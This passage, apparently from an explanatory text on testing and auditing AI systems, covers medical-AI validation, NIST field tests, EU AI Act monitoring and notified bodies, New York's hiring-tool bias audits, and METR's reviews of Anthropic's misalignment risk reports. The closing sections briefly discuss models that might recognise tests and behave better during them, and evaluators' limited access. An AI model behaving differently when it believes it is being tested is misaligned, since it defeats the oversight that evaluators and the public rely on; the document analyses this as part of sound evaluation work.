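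Alerts could also have affected the study's results by prompting doctors to order antibiotics and cultures. Both orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the model could help create the cases it appeared to predict. This effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, and all four systems had already used alerts from the old model. The researchers did not measure whether the model saved lives.

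In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a similar pattern for five other Epic models, with lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than in Epic's own figures.

### How makers test medical AI before selling it

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. As *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out, the procedure doesn't require prospective testing on people, which collects data as patients arrive instead of using old records.

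In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and found them for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Only three trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently.

In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found more testing because they counted any test described in the FDA's public summaries, whether or not the test was registered. They used a language model to read 1,227 summaries. The share describing a prospective test stayed at about 10%, but the share describing tests at several sites rose from 20% to more than 50%. When people checked a sample, the language model was right about both properties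 for about 90% of devices.

The summaries for FDA-cleared AI devices often leave out information a hospital would want. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared by 2023. Only 127 of their summaries gave the number of test sites, and the median was four. A maker may have done tests that its summary doesn't mention, so these counts could be too low.

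The figure of three devices is less worrying than the 10%, because software that measures an organ on a scan hardly needs a trial with deaths as the outcome. A prospective test includes the missing and late data that may have been removed from an archive. The increase in testing at several sites is real progress, though results from several large teaching hospitals may still be a poor guide to performance at a small rural one.

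### External validation and silent trials

The Michigan study was an external validation, a test on data from outside the model's development. An employer could validate the CV screener this way by running it on last year's applications. Recruiters assessed those applications without the program, so it can't have influenced their decisions. But the employer would need new judgements of who was qualified.

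In a silent trial, the model runs where people will use it, on data as they arrive, but staff don't see its output, so bad advice can't cause harm. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* cites a study by Kwong and colleagues in which a model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, in its first silent trial. After they fixed the problems, it reached 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

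A silent trial of the CV screener also lets the employer see which qualified people the program would have rejected, because recruiters still read every application as before while the program runs in the background. However, the employer saves no work during the trial and doesn't learn how recruiters behave once they see the program's decisions. Studying that behavior requires the kind of experiment on human oversight described earlier.

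*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, notes that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them in different ways and have no formal guidance to follow. Silent trials are easier to run before a system is in use than afterwards. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

The AI Act allows providers, alone or with future customers, to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions under a written plan before selling them. The 2026 amendment extended this option to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

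### NIST's field tests

In field testing, people use the system for a realistic purpose. NIST tried this with chatbots in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, plan meals around dietary restrictions, or plan a trip.

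NIST tested them in three ways: with a fixed list of prompts, with people who tried to make them break their rules, and with people who used them normally. Annotators then examined 508 of the resulting conversations. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. These are the annotators' scores for the fixed prompts and for normal use:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Field testing |
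|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 3.06 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.56 |

The fixed prompts made two of the applications look safer than they did in the field test, and made the meal planner look riskier. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the difference by adding a standard safety margin. But each fixed list had only three to eight prompts, and NIST is still working out how to measure the uncertainty in these scores, so the exact sizes of the gaps aren't reliable.

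In all three examples, the overall score is the worst result from the three kinds of test, so a good result in one can't offset a bad result in another, as it could in COMPL-AI's averages.

Realistic conversations are harder to mark than test questions. In 111 of 741 judgements, annotators couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. These figures exclude cases where an earlier answer made the question unnecessary. Users rated the trip planner as less risky than the annotators did, perhaps because people who never take the trip don't discover errors such as a bus that no longer runs. NIST describes the test conditions as "pseudo-real world".

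GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains that ARIA is not a certification programme, but the CV-screening company could still use its method. The company could give its screening software to a few recruiters with real vacancies and compare the outcomes with the results on its prepared test set.

### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. Providers do this under the monitoring plan in their technical documentation. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to the CV screener.

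The starting date of the monitoring duty is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. This is consistent with the amendment, which postponed only the sections that classify high-risk systems and set out their requirements. Article 72, which contains the monitoring duty, is in a different chapter. But it is hard to see how a provider can have duties for a high-risk system before the rule that makes the system high-risk applies.

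Article 72 doesn't specify what to measure or how large a change should lead to action. The easiest measure for the CV-screening company to monitor is the share of applicants the program shortlists, which needs no human judgement. It was 36.5% in the test and would be about 14% where only 5% of applicants are qualified. A sudden change suggests that the applicants or the data have changed. A steady share doesn't prove that the program is picking the right people, so the company also needs to check recall.

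### A monitoring rule for the CV screener

Suppose the plan requires a monthly check in which recruiters who can't see the program's decisions read randomly chosen applications until they have found 100 qualified people. The company counts how many of the 100 the program rejected and investigates if the count is 22 or more.

With recall at 85.7%, as in the test, the count would average about 14, but chance alone will sometimes push it to 22. If r is the true recall, the probability of an alarm in any month is

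P = Σ C(100, k) × (1 − r)^k × r^(100 − k), for k from 22 to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 100. The table compares this trigger with a more sensitive one.

| True recall | Alarm at 22 or more | Alarm at 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 85.7% (no change) | 2.4% a month: a false alarm every 41 months on average | 7.3% a month: a false alarm every 14 months |
| 80% | 35% a month: average delay 2.9 months | 54% a month: average delay 1.9 months |
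| 75% | 79% a month: average delay 1.3 months | 90% a month: average delay 1.1 months |

The delays are based on recall dropping at the start of a month and the check coming at the end. If 700 qualified people apply each month, a drop from 85.7% to 80% means that another 40 of them miss an interview every month. With the trigger at 22, about 115 more people would miss interviews before the alarm. Setting the trigger at 20 would reduce that to about 75, but the company would have to investigate three times as many false alarms. That seems worthwhile for a hiring tool, provided that staff keep taking alarms seriously after repeated false ones.

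The false-alarm rates are accurate only if the original test measured the program's recall accurately. The true recall could have been 84% all along, and alarms would then be more frequent even though nothing had changed.

The rule also takes more work where few applicants are qualified. If 35% are qualified, recruiters would read about 286 applications a month to find 100 qualified people, which takes 24 hours at five minutes each. If 5% are qualified, they would read 2,000, which takes 167 hours. An employer with few qualified applicants could combine several months of applications, but would then wait longer for an alarm.

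The company can't apply the rule alone, because the employers hold the applications. It needs contracts that require them to read the sampled applications and report the counts. The plan should also specify what follows an alarm, such as a second sample within a week and, if that confirms the drop, a recruiter's review of every rejection until the company has found the cause. Deciding this in advance keeps the sales department from having a say in whether a count of 22 is bad enough to act on.

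### Agreeing changes in advance

The remedy for drift is often to retrain the model, but a significant change can require a new approval or assessment under both US device law and the AI Act. A maker might therefore leave a deteriorating model unchanged to avoid that process.

The FDA allows device makers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without submitting each one for approval. Other changes may still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

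A plan for the CV screener might read: "Every six months, retrain the model on new applications with the same inputs. Test the new version on at least 2,000 applications not used before. Release it only if recall is at least 85% overall and differs by no more than five percentage points between groups A and B. Otherwise keep the old version and investigate." Changing the inputs or extending the screener to promotions would fall outside the plan.

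The AI Act similarly exempts changes planned in the original assessment. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, but the first outsider to read the CV-screening company's plan may be an authority investigating a complaint.

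## Audits and certification by outsiders

So far the CV-screening company has chosen its own test applicants, hired the recruiters who judged them and decided what counted as a pass. Article 43 lets it sell the program on that basis. But an outside assessor may look for problems that the company has little reason to find.

Suppose an employer pays for a second opinion before it buys. The assessor takes 300 of the 1,170 people whom the program rejected and the company's recruiters judged unqualified, and asks different recruiters to judge them again. They consider 30 of them qualified. If the same rate holds for all 1,170, and the other judgements were right, the program missed another 117 qualified people. Its recall would be 600 / 817, or 73%, instead of 86%. Because the sample is only 300 people, the figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 77%, still well below the company's 85%.

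The second group of recruiters may simply be more generous, but the company now has to explain a disagreement that its own test could not have revealed.

An outside audit works only if the assessor can see the original applications, can tell a good nurse's CV from a bad one, shares the company's definition of "qualified", and is free to report the 73% figure. Audits often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

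### Accreditation

A customer who can't judge an AI system probably can't judge the people who assess it either. National accreditation bodies therefore check each assessor against an international standard for its type of work. Jacobs and colleagues list four standards that matter for the AI Act. The last column applies them to the CV screener.

| Standard | Type of assessor | What it could judge |
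|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Whether one installed copy of the program meets a requirement |
| EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Whether the company has sound procedures and follows them |
| EN ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | How many qualified applicants the program rejects |
| EN ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, services and processes | Whether the program and its documentation meet a set of requirements |

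When Jacobs and colleagues wrote, neither the EU nor any member state had fixed which standard applies to assessments under Annex VII, the AI Act's procedure for notified bodies. The association of Europe's accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065 because assessors under Annex VII audit the quality management system and also examine the technical documentation, which is a matter for product certification. This preference isn't binding, but it gives member states a common starting point.

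An assessor accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 might be expert at examining the company's release procedure but unable to tell whether 2,000 test applicants were enough. For some procedures that cover boats and radio equipment, accreditors prefer that standard but also require auditors to be able to make professional judgements about the product. Jacobs and colleagues consider this adequate. It may be, if accreditors take "product" to include the AI, but an expert in boats may not know how to test a neural network.

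Accreditation also doesn't give the assessor a method. Two competent notified bodies could examine the same face-recognition system and disagree about how many test results to check. A draft European standard, prEN 18285, should narrow such differences. According to *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the German engineering association VDE, the standard will specify the evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements and advise notified bodies on how deeply to audit and how to sample. VDE also describes templates for the final reports.

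### The supply of notified bodies

A provider that needs an Annex VII assessment has to find a body that a member state has designated under the AI Act. The European Commission lists designated bodies in a public database called NANDO, along with the laws and procedures each one covers. A designation for medical devices does not by itself allow a body to carry out Annex VII assessments, so providers should check the listed procedures as well as the body's name.

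Firms have limited reason to seek the designation. A firm that hires AI experts to assess biometric systems under Annex VII is investing in a market that could shrink once harmonised standards arrive, because providers that follow them can choose internal control instead. Regulated products probably offer more business, because bodies that already assess medical devices or lifts can add the AI requirements to their existing work.

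A shortage of notified bodies would be a reason not to extend Annex VII assessments to hiring software, but firms are unlikely to build the capacity for these assessments before the law requires them.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The CV-screening company can get a certificate without a notified body. Any organisation can apply to a private certifier for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

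The company first decides which activities the certificate will cover. The auditor reads the company's written procedures, then interviews staff and checks records to see whether people follow those procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets additional requirements for certifiers, who need to know about AI as well as auditing.

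Such an auditor might ask who approved the screener's 85% criterion and check several releases to see whether a manager signed them off. The auditor would not normally run the program on new applicants. If the company had set its target at 60%, documented its reasons and met the target, it could still get the certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not require any particular level of performance.

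A laboratory that tested the program would have the opposite strengths. It could report that version 3.2 shortlisted 86% of qualified applicants, but that result would reveal nothing about how carefully the company would test version 3.3. An employer that plans to use the program for years has good reason to want both. It should also read the scope printed on the certificate, which may cover only one office or product line. (An employer that buys hiring software gets little reassurance from an excellent management system in the division that makes chatbots.)

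Following EN 18286, the harmonised standard on quality management, doesn't show that a program is accurate either.

### New York City's annual bias audit

New York City required outside audits of hiring software before the EU adopted the AI Act. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have it audited for bias every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

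The rules define independence fairly strictly. An auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a job with, or a direct financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The auditor's fee doesn't count as such an interest.

The auditor takes the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, and divides it by the rate for the group selected most often. The result is the impact ratio used in the four-fifths rule. If groups A and B were men and women, the CV screener's ratio would be 0.74.

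When a tool gives scores without making a selection, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If 560 people from group A and 440 from group B were in the top half of the CV screener's scores, the ratio would be 440 / 560, or 0.79. This looks slightly better than 0.74, although the program is the same.

Neither figure has to reach a particular level. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well be breaking other discrimination laws. The audit doesn't account for who was qualified, so it wouldn't show the difference in recall between the two groups. It also doesn't cover age or disability.

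*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if they disclose this.

Several employers that use the same tool may also pool their data for one audit. Suppose the tool selects 200 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women at one employer, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5. At nine other employers combined, it selects 1,800 of 4,500 men and 1,710 of 4,500 women, a ratio of 0.95. The pooled selection rates are 36.2% for women and 40% for men, a ratio of about 0.9. All ten employers can publish that ratio, including the one where the tool selects men at twice the rate of women.

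Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, examined audits done under the law and found problems with the data requirements, the choice of groups, the metrics and the reliability of the data. They work for the audit firm Eticas and built software to automate these audits, so they have an interest in the market but also know its problems firsthand.

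### How few employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, even though the law was supposed to make the audits public.

The researchers could not say how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. Some presumably used no such software, and others may have used it but concluded that the law didn't apply to them. The city's definition makes that conclusion easy to reach, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

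An employer could buy the CV screener, show every score to its recruiters and instruct them to give the score no more weight than experience or references. It could then decide that it needs no audit. The recruiters might still follow the score almost every time, as people often did in the experiments on automation bias. Nobody outside the company would see this, and the employer doesn't have to tell anyone that it considered whether it needed an audit.

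To an outsider, an employer that wrongly decides it is exempt looks the same as one that has no software, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". A missing audit is therefore not evidence of an offence, and a regulator who relies on published documents cannot tell which employers to investigate.

The same freedom may make the published audits unrepresentative. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. That could mean that most hiring tools treat groups similarly, or that employers with bad results either stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it and published nothing. The published audits don't show which explanation is right, so their average ratio would be a poor guide to hiring software in general.

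Exemption claims are easier to check under the AI Act, because an authority can search the register for providers that claim an exemption from the high-risk rules and ask for their written reasons. A similar duty in New York would have made many of the 373 employers that posted no audit give reasons that could be checked.

### What the Comptroller found

The State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audits public bodies in New York. In December 2025, his office published an audit of how the city's department had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

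The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The staff called them potential because, like the student investigators, they were uncertain about scope. But a gap this large is hard to explain by differences of interpretation alone.

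DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and problems with complaints. The department had received only two complaints about AI hiring tools in two years. The number may be low partly because complaints got lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department.

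Complaints were unlikely to be enough. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that applicants often don't know that software screened them, and that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them. Law firms and consultants have told employers to expect stricter enforcement. They may be right, but they sell compliance advice, and a promise of better enforcement is weaker evidence than completed investigations would be. Better enforcement would help most with employers that clearly fall under the law, but the law's definition would still depend on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

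Illinois, by contrast, doesn't require an audit. Amendments to its Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, instead require employers to give notice of AI in employment decisions and prohibit its discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer can't escape the prohibition by deciding that its tool plays only a small part in recruiters' decisions. But without an audit, an applicant who suspects discrimination has no published figures to start from. The two approaches would work better together.

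### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Assessing the most advanced AI models is harder for outsiders than auditing for bias in New York, because nobody has agreed on what to calculate. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its second report on catastrophic risks from its own systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, from "very low" to "low".

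Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this conclusion on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists ways the conclusion could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is not a third-party review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

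METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its own review of the misalignment section on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

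If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, it may not stay low when the next model is more capable, even if Anthropic's safety work remains just as good.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not gather their own evidence. This access was still useful, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

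The terms soon changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

METR published two results of this deeper access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed a threshold the company had set as an early warning. Companies that judge their own models against such thresholds have an obvious incentive to conclude that they haven't crossed them.

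In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose how much they depended on the redacted evidence. Readers have to take more of this deeper November assessment on trust than they do the lightweight October review, whose argument they can follow from start to finish.

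Redaction on this scale is avoidable. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

### Assessors who depend on the assessed

A certifier that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. The best-known failure of a notified body in EU product law involved the French manufacturer PIP, which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, audited PIP's quality management system and found nothing wrong. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to examine the implants or make unannounced visits, and had to act only if there was evidence that the implants might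 not meet the requirements.

Accreditation is one response to this problem, since an accreditation body can withdraw recognition from a careless assessor. But the body can check only a sample of the assessor's work, so it may also need a warning sign before it looks closely.

Liability is another response. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, and in *Schmitt* the court left national law to decide when victims can claim. An assessor that might have to pay for a missed fault has a reason to look harder. Liability works best when victims know that they have been harmed and what harmed them. A patient with a ruptured implant can trace the manufacturer and the notified body, but a nurse whom the CV screener wrongly rejected probably assumes that another applicant was better qualified.

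Having someone other than the paying company choose the auditor may do more to keep audits independent. In the cases that the AI Office supervises, the Commission delegates the assessment to a notified body and the provider pays. New York could have done something similar by having the city assign auditors, so that an auditor with a reputation for finding problems would get as much work as any other.

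Evaluators can depend on a company through social ties as well as money. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR still isn't independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

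Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges's stronger argument is that Anthropic has more power over its evaluators, because it can end METR's access at any time, while a bank can't remove its supervisor.

An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. The October review was also blunt. But all these reviews ultimately agreed that the risk was low, so nobody knows what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model. A legal right of access would make the outcome depend less on Anthropic's goodwill.

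### Access to the model's internals

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that many assessors have too little access to the systems they assess. With black-box access, they see only a system's outputs. White-box access adds its internal workings, such as the model's parameters and the calculations behind an answer. "Outside-the-box" access covers related material, such as the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

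Random black-box tests easily miss rare failures. An assessor with white-box access can search for them by calculating which changes to an input would shift the output most. The assessor can also retrain a copy of the model to see whether it has an ability that ordinary tests didn't reveal. Black-box access can also leave the assessor dependent on the company's servers, with no way to confirm that the version under test is the one customers get.

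Companies reply that the parameters are valuable and that a leak can't be undone. To guard against leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that an assessor could analyse the model remotely through software that never releases a copy, work in a secure room on the company's premises, or sign a confidentiality agreement with legal penalties. Under METR's arrangement with Anthropic, evaluators use the company's offices and equipment. This may protect secrets well, but it also means the evaluators work on machines that Anthropic controls.

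Annex VII gives assessors access in stages, with the trained model last. Casper and colleagues would presumably want access to the model sooner. For the CV screener, the order seems sensible, because the most important question is how recruiters decided who was qualified, and inspecting the model's parameters won't answer it. For a general-purpose model that may recognise a test and behave better during it, white-box access as a last resort could come too late.

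### Standards for the auditors themselves

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that both sides know in advance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes auditing AI the same way. The auditor would turn a law into specific criteria, ask the company for evidence on each, and give an opinion on whether the company meets them. The framework uses Local Law 144 as its example. It would make audits by different firms easier to compare, but it can't help if an employer decides that it doesn't need an audit.

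In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this approach is premature for the risk that humans lose control of advanced AI. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and companies' claims about it are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, wants evaluators to behave more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy the safety methods that work, and outside scientists could judge the evaluators' work.

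The last of these is also an answer to Gyges. If readers can see the evidence, an evaluator too friendly with a company will find it harder to hide a weak argument. But the company has to be willing to release the evidence, and Anthropic's redactions in November removed much of what readers would have needed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are.

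Cotra's argument applies less to hiring software, for which a useful criterion is easy to state even if people disagree about the number. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle there. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, points out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. The second opinion on the CV screener could meet that standard with little work. Another assessor could judge the same 300 applications in 25 hours, at five minutes per CV. A confidentiality agreement would protect the applicants, and the assessor could publish only how many were qualified.
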